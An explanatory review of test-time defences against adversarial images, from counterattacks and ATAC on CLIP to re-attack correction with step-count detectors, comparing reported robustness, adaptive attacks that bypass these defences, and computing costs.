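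Diffusion defences use a second model and are similar to the searches in the table at the start, but not the same. They matter here because researchers have kept re-testing them, while defences that search with the classifier's own gradients have received much less attention since 2022.

### Replies, and the searches that nobody has re-tested

None of the developers of the five defences seems to have published a reply to Croce and colleagues, but Alfarra and colleagues had already made a relevant argument in their own paper. They accept that an attacker who knows about the anti-adversary layer can fool it with images that fool the base model, but they call this the least realistic kind of attacker. They argue that if two systems tie in the worst case, the better choice is the one that resists attackers who can only send queries.

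This argument is consistent with the re-test, which ended in a tie. But accepting the argument means giving up the claim that the layer makes a model more robust to an informed attacker. The argument also wouldn't apply to Hedge Defense, the reverse attack or AID-Purifier, which did worse than a tie.

No outside evaluator seems to have tested the label-by-label searches. Neither the Most Confident Neighbor search of 2018 nor Adversarial pNML, its one-step version from 2021, was among the nine defences. Every accuracy figure for them comes from their developers' own attacks.

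Of the defences that outsiders have tested, Hedge Defense is the most similar to Adversarial pNML. Both start from an adversarially trained network, take every label into account and move the image as far as the attacker is allowed to. Hedge Defense's score fell by 4.7 points in the re-test. The same drop would take Adversarial pNML from 66.4% to 61.7% on the network of Carmon and colleagues, still above the base model's 59.53% under AutoAttack. The two defences might not respond alike, so the comparison only shows that the margin between a real gain and none is small.

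The gap may exist partly because re-testing a defence takes a specialist days or weeks and brings little credit if the defence is not well known. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether AI agents can re-test published defences against adversarial images by themselves. The task suits automation because success is easy to verify by running the defended model on the attacked images and counting the errors. The benchmark's developers judged it hard but not impossible for the language models of early 2025.

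## Do counterattacks protect models that match images with text?

CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. OpenAI released it in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with their captions. One part, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a phrase. To classify a photograph, the user writes a description for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the label whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the picture's. Users can therefore choose new labels without any further training. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $t_i$ is the embedding of label $i$, the probabilities are

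$$F(x)_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(e(x),t_i)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(e(x),t_j)/T)} .$$

The constant $T$ is usually 0.01. At that value, a label whose similarity is only 0.03 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable, so an attacker doesn't have to rotate the embedding much.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured how vulnerable CLIP is to attack. Over 16 collections of images, it classified 61.5% of clean images correctly on average. Ten steps of PGD reduced this to 2.7% at an attack radius of 1/255 and to 0.1% at 4/255, which is half the usual radius for CIFAR-10. Adversarial fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on attacked images, helps against attacks but greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. The best fine-tuned model in their comparison kept 28.8% accuracy at 1/255 but reached only 42.3% on clean images. Xing, Zhao and Sebe therefore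 looked for a defence that leaves CLIP unchanged.

### Pushing the embedding away from where it arrived

Their test-time counterattack searches for the small change that moves the image's embedding as far as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\xi} \|e(x+\delta)-e(x)\| .$$

A successful attack moves an image's embedding to where the model misclassifies it, so the defence tries to move the embedding away from there. It uses PGD to search within a radius $\xi$ of 4/255 around the received image. The search starts from random noise because the embedding has moved zero distance at the received image, which would give PGD no direction to follow. PGD takes two steps, or five when the defender expects attacks at 4/255. The defence then averages the changes from all the steps, with most of the weight on the last, and classifies the resulting image.

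This objective doesn't use a label. For small changes, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ move the embedding equally far, so a step back toward the clean image scores the same as a step further away. The scores differ only if the encoder responds unevenly to the two steps. For instance, if the attack has already pushed the embedding about as far as it will go in one direction, a step back will change it more than a step onward.

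Moving every embedding would also spoil clean images, so the defence has a trigger. It adds random noise $n$ to the image and measures the relative movement of the embedding, or drift:

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\|e(x+n)-e(x)\|}{\|e(x)\|} .$$

If the drift is below 0.2, the defence treats the image as suspiciously stable and runs the counterattack. Otherwise it classifies the noisy image without a counterattack.

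| Defence on ordinary CLIP, 16 datasets | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise | 61.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.4% | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.6% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Averaging over crops and flips | 61.8% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| Counterattack | 59.8% | 39.2% | 20.6% |

The clean accuracy given for the counterattack is for two steps. With the five steps used at 4/255, it falls to 56.0%. The loss varies widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the defence scores 81.2% on clean images, the same as random noise alone, so the noise seems to account for the whole 4-point loss. On ImageNet, noise alone barely lowers accuracy, but the counterattack lowers clean accuracy from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five, so the trigger must be firing on many clean images.

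A longer search doesn't always help on attacked images either. At 1/255, accuracy on most datasets peaked within three steps and then declined. Xing and colleagues advise using no more than three steps if the strength of the attack is unknown. Pesso and colleagues had also found that their defence did slightly better with a crude search than with a more precise one.

The counterattack works less well on models that have had adversarial fine-tuning. At 1/255, it raised the accuracy of two such models by only 2.5 and 2.1 points, though a third, fine-tuned without labels, gained 13.9. Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes the encoder far less sensitive to small changes in the pixels, so the counterattack can't change the encoder's output as much.

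In all these tests, the attacker had CLIP's parameters but did not know about the defence. The scores therefore measure protection against transfer attacks from the base model.

### Are attacked images more stable or less?

Xing and colleagues found that weak noise moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones. They call this behaviour false stability, and their trigger detects it. It seems to be the opposite of what Wu, Pan and colleagues had based Hedge Defense on, which was the finding that wrong predictions on attacked images are easier to change than right ones.

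The two groups measured different things. Wu, Pan and colleagues used adversarially trained classifiers and counted changed labels. Their main evidence came from a second attack, which, unlike random noise, searches for the most damaging direction. Xing and colleagues used a model without adversarial training and measured how far its embedding moved, whether or not the label changed. An image can be close to a decision boundary, where a small change in the right direction changes its label, and still have an embedding that barely moves when noise is added.

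Where the attack stops also matters. In Hedge Defense's tests, random noise undid most FAB attacks on an ordinary network, because FAB stops just past the boundary. Even Hedge Defense couldn't undo PGD, which keeps going after the label has changed. The results for CLIP fit this pattern: Xing and colleagues attacked it with PGD, and random noise recovered almost nothing.

Attacked images can drift less or more than clean ones, depending on the amount of noise. As the noise grew, the drift of clean images rose steadily, while that of attacked images rose disproportionately. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) also finds that attacked images drift less than clean ones under weak noise and more under strong noise, so it tests images with strong noise and corrects those that drift most.

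Xing and colleagues explain false stability with a first-order argument. For small noise, the embedding moves by about $Jn$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. PGD follows the directions in which the encoder responds most strongly. Random noise has only a tiny component in any one direction, so they conclude that it hardly moves an attacked image. But this conclusion doesn't follow. If each entry of the noise is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the average squared movement is

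$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|^2 = \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\sum_{j,k}J_{jk}^2 .$$

One strong direction adds to this sum, so by itself it makes the image less stable. Attacked images can be more stable only if their derivatives are smaller overall. This might happen if PGD tends to end in flat regions, but the argument does not show that it does.

False stability is also an unreliable sign of how badly an attack has damaged an image. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) measured drift under weak noise on 20 datasets at several attack radii and found that it did not consistently fall as attacks grew stronger. On sketches, it rose between 1/255 and 4/255, then fell at 8/255. A threshold that suits one attack may therefore miss another. On images of everyday objects, accuracy with the counterattack was 78.8% against a one-step attack at 1/255, but only 26.3% against a 100-step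 attack at 4/255.

### A correction that scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, object that moving an embedding away from a bad place does not mean moving it toward the right one. Their defence estimates a direction for the move from altered views of the image. It flips the image and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees each way, which gives five views $x_1,\dots,x_5$. These changes rarely alter what CLIP recognises in a clean picture, but they disrupt the precise pattern of an attack. Write $u_i = e(x_i)-e(x)$ for the movement from the received image to view $i$, and $\bar u$ for the average movement. The defence checks how well the five movements agree:

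$$c(x) = \frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(u_i,\bar u).$$

If the agreement exceeds 0.85, the defence replaces the embedding with $e(x)+7\bar u$. Otherwise it leaves it alone. The method needs no gradients and no inner attack, and it changes the embedding directly instead of the pixels. (Su and Balogh print the movements with the opposite sign, which would carry the embedding away from the views. Their explanation only makes sense in the direction given here, and the agreement score is the same either way.)

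Against 10-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC's accuracy averaged 80.9% over 13 datasets, compared with 19.7% for the counterattack. But its accuracy on clean images was only 60.2%. The difference was most striking on a dataset where the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in. ATAC was right on 16.5% of the clean photographs and 65.6% of the attacked ones.

An attacker running untargeted PGD uses the true label, in this case where a photograph was taken, to compute the perturbation. The attack raises the loss on that label, so it moves the embedding away from that label in particular. Anyone who can recover the direction of the movement and reverse it has a clue to the label. A small perturbation made without reference to the label can't add such evidence.

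Multiplying by 7 takes advantage of this clue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack moves the embedding of a cat photograph 1 unit away from "cat", and that a rotation undoes 0.3 of that. The defence multiplies the 0.3 by 7 and moves the embedding back by 2.1 units, which leaves it 1.1 units closer to "cat" than the clean image was. If CLIP had misclassified the clean photograph, this overshoot might correct it.

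Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on clean images, because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged. ATAC's accuracy was 80.9% under attack but 60.2% on clean images, so an attacker could have lowered it by submitting the originals. A score above clean accuracy therefore means that the attack was a poor one against that defence.

### How much of the score came from the trace of the label?

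Su and Balogh tested their explanation by varying how much the attack revealed about the true label. One variant increased the radius to 127.5/255, half the full range of pixel values, which should strengthen the trace. Another stopped as soon as CLIP made an error. A third ignored labels and moved the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, much as the counterattack does. The fourth was a targeted attack, which raised the probability of a chosen wrong label. The table gives averages over six datasets.

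| Attack computed on CLIP | CLIP alone | With ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| Untargeted PGD, 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| Untargeted, stopped at the first error | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Ignoring labels | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Targeted | 0.2% | 35.4% |

On clean images from these six datasets, ATAC averages about 58% accuracy. All three attacks that revealed less about the true label lowered its average below that, and a larger radius helped the defence, as the explanation predicts. Su and Balogh write that the advantage on attacked images disappears completely. This is almost right, but on a dataset of textures, ATAC still scored 49.7% against the early-stopped attack, compared with 38.5% on clean images.

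The targeted attack is the most informative comparison because it is nearly as effective as the untargeted one against CLIP alone. Suppose a targeted attack moves the embedding of a cat photograph toward "truck". Reversing that movement brings the embedding back toward that of the clean image, but going too far only moves it away from "truck", which gives little help in choosing among the other labels. The targeted attack cut the defence's accuracy by more than half without using any knowledge of the defence.

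AutoAttack also includes targeted attacks, and Su and Balogh report 60.2% accuracy against it at 4/255 on the same six datasets. But AutoAttack runs its later attacks only on images that withstood the earlier ones. When an evaluator runs it on CLIP alone, without the defense, the earlier attacks succeed on almost every image, so hardly any are left for the targeted attacks.

Most evaluations of defences for CLIP use untargeted attacks computed on the undefended model. Any defence that reverses an attack's movement and overshoots could benefit from the same trace.

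### Attacking the trigger

An attacker who knows about a trigger can try to avoid it, so that the system classifies the altered image without correcting it. Or they can provoke the correction and make it lead to a wrong label. Su and Balogh designed one attack of each kind for ATAC. In the notation above, with $e^*$ for the corrected embedding and $L$ for the loss on the true label, the attacker changes the image to maximise

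$$\text{avoiding:}\quad L(e,y) - c(x') \qquad\qquad \text{provoking:}\quad L(e^*,y) + c(x') .$$

The avoiding attack searches for an error in the uncorrected prediction while keeping the agreement between the views low. The provoking attack searches for an error after the correction while keeping the agreement high. The counterattack acts when the drift is low, so the second term in each attack's objective changes sign against it.

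The threshold turns the correction either on or off, so it has no useful gradient. Su and Balogh replace it with a steep but smooth curve while they compute the attack. At an agreement of 0.80 the curve applies 12% of the correction, and at 0.90 it applies 88%. The rest of ATAC is differentiable, so the attacker faces no other obstacle. For the counterattack, they approximate the search with a single step and use EoT to average the drift over many random draws.

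They ran both attacks for 10 steps at 4/255 on six datasets, four of them different from those in the previous table.

| Defence | PGD on CLIP alone | Provoking attack | Avoiding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterattack | 16.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| ATAC | 76.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |

The reported averages are slightly unreliable. ATAC's six scores under ordinary PGD average 79.7%, not 76.7%, and the adaptive averages are off by up to half a point. The adaptive scores are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that Su and Balogh used about 240 images per dataset. Neither problem is large enough to change the result.

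Su and Balogh suggest that the avoiding attack did worse against ATAC because its two aims conflict. Untargeted PGD raises the loss by pushing the embedding away from the true label, but that push also makes the views agree, which is the trigger the attack is trying to avoid. If they are right, an attack that avoids the trigger while aiming at a chosen wrong label might work better, but they didn't test one.

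ATAC's developers describe its remaining 7.2% accuracy as nontrivial, and it is better than the near-zero accuracy of CLIP alone. Two adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP average 6.8% and 7.6% on the same six datasets under ordinary PGD at 4/255. ATAC is about as robust and far more accurate on clean images (57%, compared with 33% and 34%). That would be a real achievement if it held up, but the 7.2% comes from the developers' own 10-step attack, which had no targeted version, and a stronger attack could easily remove most of it.

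Xing and colleagues had already described an adaptive attack on their own defence. It maximises the classification loss on the counterattacked image and replaces the defence's search with one gradient step from random noise, so that the attacker can differentiate through it. They acknowledge that this attack may break the defence but don't report accuracy under it. Su and Balogh's provoking attack uses the same one-step approximation, and the 1.3% accuracy under it suggests that the warning was justified.

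### The successors of 2026

Several later defences try to fix the counterattack's weaknesses, mostly by changing when or how strongly the correction acts. The scores below come from different datasets and attack radii, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Defence | Test | Attack on CLIP alone | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view counterattack | 10 datasets, 4/255 | 45.2% | 17.5% |
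| ReACT-CLIP | 12 datasets, 4/255 | 61.0% | none in the main tests |
| Backdoor probe | ImageNet, 1/255 | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| ET3 | 16 datasets, 1/255 | 19.6% | none in this comparison |

#### Counterattacks on several views

Kim and Um run the counterattack on the received image and on one slightly altered copy, then average the two sets of similarity scores. They also reverse the trigger, treating a larger movement of the embedding as a sign of more damage. To measure this movement, the defence slightly rotates, shifts or rescales the image and sometimes blurs it, adds noise or changes its colours. The embeddings of attacked images move more than those of clean ones, and the movement grows steadily with the strength of the attack. A smooth curve centred on a movement of 0.7 sets the strength of the counterattack, but it is so steep that it acts almost like a threshold.

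Under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, this defence averaged 45.2% robust accuracy, compared with 6.8% for the original counterattack. Its clean accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as CLIP's 58.9%. The geometric changes matter most. Removing the rotations, shifts and rescaling lowered robust accuracy from 45.2% to 6.0%, whereas removing the blur, noise or colour changes lowered it by at most 3 points.

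Kim and Um's adaptive attack runs the whole defence at each of its 100 steps and uses BPDA to approximate the defence's gradient with the identity. It reduced accuracy to 17.5%. This is a serious test, but the identity can be a poor substitute for the real gradient, as Lee and Kim's attack on a diffusion defence showed. An attack that differentiates through the counterattack's four steps might find more errors.

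A simpler way to get past the reversed trigger is to use a weaker attack. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, tested the multi-view defence on 12 datasets and measured 33.3% accuracy against attacks with a radius of 4/255, but only 23.7% at 1/255. The weaker attack probably moves too few images past the threshold. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so an attacker with the larger radius can submit the images from the weaker attack. The defence's worst-case accuracy at 4/255 in that test is therefore at most 23.7%.

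#### Matching the correction to the image

ReACT-CLIP deals with this problem by choosing a different strength for each image. It adds weak noise and strong noise and measures the drift under each, $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$. The relative increase is

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}}}{d_{\text{low}}} - 1 .$$

False stability makes $d_{\text{low}}$ small for attacked images, so the ratio is large for them and tends to grow with the attack radius. The defence then makes ten noisy copies of the image, with more noise if $r$ is larger, and averages their embeddings. It moves the original embedding to this average and then the same distance again in the same direction. The defence corrects an image only if $r$ plus a measure of how much the label probabilities change under slight rotation and similar changes is at least 0.7. With this rule, 95% of the clean images that CLIP classifies correctly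 pass unaltered, and the defence flags 93% of successful attacks at 1/255 and nearly all stronger ones.

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy under 10-step PGD stays almost constant as the perturbation limit rises, at 58.5% for 1/255, 61.0% for 4/255, 59.9% for 8/255 and 59.8% for 16/255. The best earlier defence in the comparison falls from 55.9% to 13.3% over the same range. Malik and colleagues attack only the images that CLIP alone classifies correctly, 66.5% of the total, and leave the others clean, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from other studies.

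The ReACT-CLIP paper presents constant accuracy as the defence's main strength, but this is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Under 100-step PGD, accuracy rises with the attack radius, from 59.0% at 1/255 to 64.3% at 16/255. An attacker allowed the larger radius would therefore do better to use the smaller perturbation, as with the multi-view defence. ATAC also improved as the radius grew, because a longer push leaves a clearer trace. ReACT-CLIP overshoots in a similar way, so it may benefit from the same trace. A targeted attack would help to show whether it does.

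In their main tests, Malik and colleagues computed all the attacks against undefended CLIP. They argue that this is realistic because attackers can download the model but don't know what a user has added to it. The results therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the defense, and don't show how well it works against an attacker who deliberately triggers the correction or avoids triggering it.

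#### A backdoor that detects attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, build their trigger into the model. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model respond in a chosen way to a particular signal, and attackers usually plant it. Here the defender plants one that responds to attacks. Wang and colleagues first attack 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measure how the attacks change the activity inside one of CLIP's layers on average. From that change they derive an input direction $t$ that clean images hardly use. They also choose an output direction $v$, based on an arbitrary phrase such as "a white teapot", and edit the layer's weights:

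$$W' = W + \frac{v\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|^2}.$$

Any activity along $t$ now produces an extra output along $v$. If the output along $v$ exceeds a threshold, the defence treats the image as attacked. It then takes two steps of the 2025 counterattack and one step that brings the layer's activity closer to what is normal for clean images.

On 16 datasets at 1/255, this defence raised average accuracy from 1.0% to 52.3%, compared with 24.5% for the original counterattack. Its accuracy on clean images was 61.1%. Without the two counterattack steps, accuracy under attack was only 22.3%. The defence seems to depend less on the label trace than ATAC does. On ImageNet at 4/255, it scored 36.1% against targeted PGD and 34.6% against PGD that attacks the match between the image and its correct text.

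The adaptive attack raises the edited model's loss and penalises any response above the threshold. With a small weight on the penalty, it reduced accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 from 39.6% to 27.2%. With ten times the weight, accuracy was 34.7%, because the attack then put too much emphasis on keeping the response below the threshold. Trying several weights on each image and keeping whichever works might lower accuracy below 27.2%.

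This attack only tries to avoid the correction. It searches for errors that the edited model makes before the three correction steps and does not target the result of those steps. Against both the original counterattack and ATAC, attacks that provoked the correction did more damage than attacks that avoided it. Wang and colleagues do not report an attack that provokes the correction, so the result of 27.2% after 10 steps at the smallest of the usual radii provides little evidence about the worst case.

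#### Lowering the energy

ET3, by Mirza and colleagues, is an energy-guided defence presented at the CVPR conference in 2026 as provable. It changes the image to lower the model's energy, a quantity that researchers usually define from the logits $o_c$ as

$$E(z) = -\log\sum_c \exp(o_c(z)), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial o_c} = -F(z)_c .$$

The derivative shows that lowering the energy pushes up every logit in proportion to its label's probability. After a successful attack, the wrong label has the highest probability, so its logit gets the strongest push. The right label can overtake it only if its own logit responds to changes in the image strongly enough to make up the difference. A proof that lower energy means a correct answer must therefore assume something about how the logits respond near the attacked image. Such a guarantee covers only images that meet that assumption, and is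 weaker than a certificate that no change within a given radius can alter the label.

Tests on ordinary CLIP suggest that few attacked images would meet such a condition. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, ET3 averaged 19.6% accuracy on images attacked at 1/255 and lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 58.0%. At 4/255, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.3% or less in each of four groups of datasets, even though the attack was not tailored to the defence. Wang and colleagues were testing a rival method, but they report using its original settings. If those settings carry out the search that the proof describes, the proof's assumptions must fail for nearly all of the images attacked at 4/255.

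## Is the correction useful against an attacker who does not know about it?

Most of the correction's large gains on CLIP were against attacks on the model alone. Such attacks are realistic because an attacker can send the same images to every service that might use CLIP. The defender gets these gains without retraining anything. If a defender expects only this kind of attacker, accuracy under transfer attacks matters more than worst-case accuracy.

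An attacker who doesn't know about the defence can still choose from many attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. A useful defence therefore has to work against the whole range of common attacks. Morimoto, Morita and Ono tested their method, re-attack rectification, against seven of them.

### Attacking the image until its label changes

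Once a detector flags an image, Morimoto and colleagues' corrector runs an untargeted attack on it and outputs the new label as soon as the label changes. The anti-adversary layer does the opposite. The corrector treats every image it receives as adversarial, so it needs no training and no carefully chosen search radius.

Morimoto and colleagues tried three inner attacks. The first computes a single gradient and takes longer and longer steps along it. The second is the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start. The third, DeepFool, treats the boundaries between labels as flat, moves to the nearest one and repeats from there.

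The method relies on attackers making small changes. Let $C(x)$ be the model's label for a correctly classified image $x$, and let $\delta^*$ be the smallest change that alters it. Every smaller change leaves the label alone, so a tiny step back toward the clean image restores it:

$$C\big(x+(1-\mu)\,\delta^*\big)=C(x)\quad\text{for small } \mu>0 .$$

The defender doesn't know $x$ or $\delta^*$ and has to find the way back from the attacked image. Morimoto and colleagues show that the gradient gives the right direction under two assumptions, that only two labels matter and that the model is linear. Write $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$ for the right label's logit minus the wrong label's. The shortest Euclidean change that makes $s$ negative points along $-w$. At the attacked image $x_a$, the loss on the wrong label is $\log(1+e^{s(x_a)})$, and its gradient is

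$$\nabla L = F(x_a)_y\, w ,$$

where $y$ is the right label. Raising this loss moves the image along $+w$, straight back across the boundary.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that there are only two labels. In that case, any change of label gives the right answer, and linearity just ensures that the gradient leads to the boundary. With ten or a thousand labels, the search may reach another wrong label first. This is unlikely for a minimal adversarial example, which is right next to the region with the correct label, but becomes more likely as the image moves deeper into the wrong region.

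### Results against seven attacks

Morimoto and colleagues tested the corrector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each combination of dataset and attack, they took 1,000 images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The corrector restored the original label for 91.1% to 100% of them, depending on the combination and the inner attack. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with the one-gradient inner attack. Distances are Euclidean lengths. The last column is 1 if the correction points opposite to the attack and 0 if the two are at right angles.

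| Attack | Distance moved by the attack | Distance moved by the correction | Labels restored | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1.139 | 0.006 | 99.2% | 0.45 |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.003 | 100% | 0.83 |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.007 | 100% | 0.48 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.157 | 0.003 | 100% | 0.57 |
| JSMA (few pixels, uses gradients) | 0.724 | 0.008 | 99.4% | 0.04 |
| LocalSearch (few pixels, uses probabilities) | 5.756 | 0.035 | 91.1% | 0.00 |
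| HopSkipJump (uses labels only) | 0.468 | 0.003 | 100% | 0.21 |

The corrections are tiny compared with the attacks. Against LocalSearch, the correction was at right angles to the attack and still restored nine labels in ten, which the linear argument can't explain. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that the misclassified region is often a small pocket inside the correctly classified one, so leaving it in almost any direction restores the correct label.

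A test with random noise supports this. The test took the most common label across 25 noisy copies of each attacked image. If the boundary were flat, this should succeed only about half the time. On ImageNet, at the best noise level tried, it restored 98.8% of BIM images, compared with 99.1% for the re-attack. Noise was much less consistent than the re-attack, however. It restored at most 42% of LocalSearch images, and the best noise level varied with the attack and the dataset.

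These attacks suit the method because they end very close to the boundary. Standard PGD continues after the label has changed and often uses most of the perturbation it is allowed. A perturbation that changed all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 would have a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than six times the average for BIM in the table. In the Hedge Defense paper, attacking images that PGD had made an adversarially trained network misclassify returned only 66% of them to the true label. That test used a different network and attack, so the size of the drop here is uncertain. But an attacker who doesn't know that a corrector exists can still push an image deep into the wrong region by running PGD with its usual settings.

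### Targeted attacks and speech

Targeted attacks are harder to undo because the wrong label's region may not border the right label's region. Morimoto and colleagues aimed attacks at the labels the model ranked second to fifth for each clean image. The table shows the share of labels restored with DeepFool as the inner attack.

| Targeted attack | CIFAR-10, second label | CIFAR-10, fifth label | ImageNet, second label | ImageNet, fifth label |
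|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 96.6% | 12.2% | 91.5% | 14.4% |
| BIM | 99.4% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.7% | 84.5% | 98.7% | 81.3% |
| JSMA | 99.5% | 75.8% | 99.3% | 82.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.2% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 56.7% |

The one-step failures are less serious than they look, because reaching the fifth label on CIFAR-10 took a perturbation with an average length of 9.18, or about 42/255 per pixel value, which is five times the usual attack radius. The steady decline under the other attacks is more worrying. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so even the fifth-ranked label is among the model's more plausible ones, and an attacker could aim for any of the 995 below it. Morimoto and colleagues traced some failures to a third label's region lying between those of the wrong and right labels, and others to a gradient that pointed into the wrong neighbouring region.

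The corrector also works on sound without changes. On recordings of ten spoken commands, it restored 97.9% to 100% of labels after five kinds of attack. All five attacks were untargeted and used gradients, so the test left out the conditions under which the corrector had performed worst on images.

### Detecting an attack by counting steps

The corrector depends on its detector. Morimoto and colleagues paired it with one that, like the corrector, relies on adversarial examples being close to the decision boundary. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) initially estimated how far an image has to move before its label changes. For CIFAR-10, the estimate averaged 0.385 for clean images, 0.274 after a one-step attack, 0.033 after BIM and 0.0005 after the Carlini-Wagner attack. Computing it could take over 1,000 seconds per image, so they instead count the steps a new attack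 needs to change the label.

The simplest version of the detector runs an attack on 1,000 clean images and records how many steps it takes to change each image's label. It then flags any input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average, which should flag about 10% of clean images. On ImageNet, BIM needed about one step to change the label of an adversarial image and four for a clean one. The detector caught 95.2% of adversarial images and let 89.6% of clean ones through.

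Morimoto and colleagues tested the whole system, with this detector added, against four attacks. The table shows the results when the detector uses BIM as its attack and the corrector uses the one-gradient method.

| Images | Attacked images flagged | Attacked images classified correctly | Clean images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 97.8% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 88.7% | 86.6% |
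| ImageNet | 99.3% | 98.0% | 87.6% |

The weakest result was for one-step attacks on CIFAR-10. The detector flagged 81.2% of those images and the system classified 63.2% correctly, so the corrector fixed only about 78% of the flagged images, compared with 99.2% in the earlier test. That test used a different classifier and different attack settings, which suggests that the near-perfect scores depend on both.

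### What happens to clean images

The corrector stops only when the label changes, so if the detector flags a correctly classified clean image, the system will misclassify it. Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the corrector turns such an image into a new adversarial example. This happened to 3.6% to 17.3% of clean images across their detectors and datasets. The detector with the fewest false alarms flagged only 77.5% of attacked images.

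The detector also can't verify a correction. It flags images that lie just across a boundary, and a corrected image lies there too, so the detector would probably flag it again.

Most systems receive far more clean images than attacked ones. Suppose one CIFAR-10 image in 1,000 is attacked. Out of a million images, the system in the table would correct 887 attacked ones and introduce errors on about 134,000 clean ones, or roughly 150 new errors for each one corrected. If all errors count equally, the defence is worth using only when more than about 13% of images are attacked. A stricter threshold would cause fewer errors on clean images but miss more attacks. For the self-driving car that Morimoto and colleagues use as their example, misreading one clean sign in eight would probably be worse than the attacks.

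### Attackers who know about the step count

An attacker can get past the detector by pushing the image deeper into the wrong region until its step count looks normal. The system then treats the image as clean and never corrects it. Zhao and colleagues tried this by requiring a larger logit lead in the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, raising the lead from 0 to 6 increased the average step count from 1.4 to 24.5, while the Euclidean size of the change only doubled, from 0.41 to 0.82.

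On MNIST, their detector still caught every image up to a lead of 15 and missed about 3% at a lead of 20. They then added the autoencoder from MagNet, which flags large changes, and no attack got past both. But they didn't try to fool the autoencoder in their attack, and Carlini and Wagner had already broken MagNet in 2017.

Zhao and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 test on an adversarially trained network. The detector cut the success rate of an attack with no required lead from 72% to 0%, and no attack setting succeeded more than 3% of the time. Adversarial training accounts for part of this, because attacks with a lead of 15 or more failed even without the detector. They don't report the same test on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where an attack with a larger lead would be much easier.

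They also considered adding the step count to the attacker's loss, but called this infeasible and didn't test it. The count has no useful gradient, and an attack without gradients would have to run the detector's own attack repeatedly. Tramèr and colleagues had already overcome this obstacle with their binary search, which relies only on whether the detector flags an input. They used it against another detector that counts steps, from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019), and reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 1% with no detections. Yu and colleagues had reported catching 49% of adaptive attacks on ImageNet with a false-alarm rate of 20%.

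That detector rejects images that need too many steps, while the detector of Zhao and colleagues rejects those that need too few. Both patterns occur, since Yu and colleagues found that ordinary attacks on ImageNet ended close to the boundary, while attacks optimised to withstand random noise ended far from it. Zhao's detector only looks for low counts and can't catch attacks that end far from the boundary, so it should be easier to fool than the one that Tramèr and colleagues defeated. No outside evaluator seems to have tested Zhao's detector.

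### What the search costs

A test-time search takes computing time on every image, even when no one is attacking. Croce and colleagues measured how much longer each defence took than its base model. Su and Balogh used a single graphics card to time defences for CLIP, including R-TPT, which adjusts the text descriptions separately for each image.

| Defence | Base model | Time compared with the base model |
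|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | CIFAR-10 classifier | 8 times |
| AID-Purifier | CIFAR-10 classifier | 40 times |
| Hedge Defense | CIFAR-10 classifier | 46 times |
| Reverse attack | CIFAR-10 classifier | 407 times |
| Self-supervised purification | CIFAR-10 classifier | 518 times |
| ATAC | CLIP | 5 times |
| Counterattack | CLIP | 6 times |
| R-TPT | CLIP | 252 times |

These ratios depend on the hardware and the code, but the larger ones would rule out many uses. A service that needs ten graphics cards without a defence would need about 4,000 to run the reverse attack. The counterattack on CLIP causes a much smaller slowdown. It takes 20.7 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 3.6 seconds for CLIP alone, a difference of about 17 milliseconds per image.

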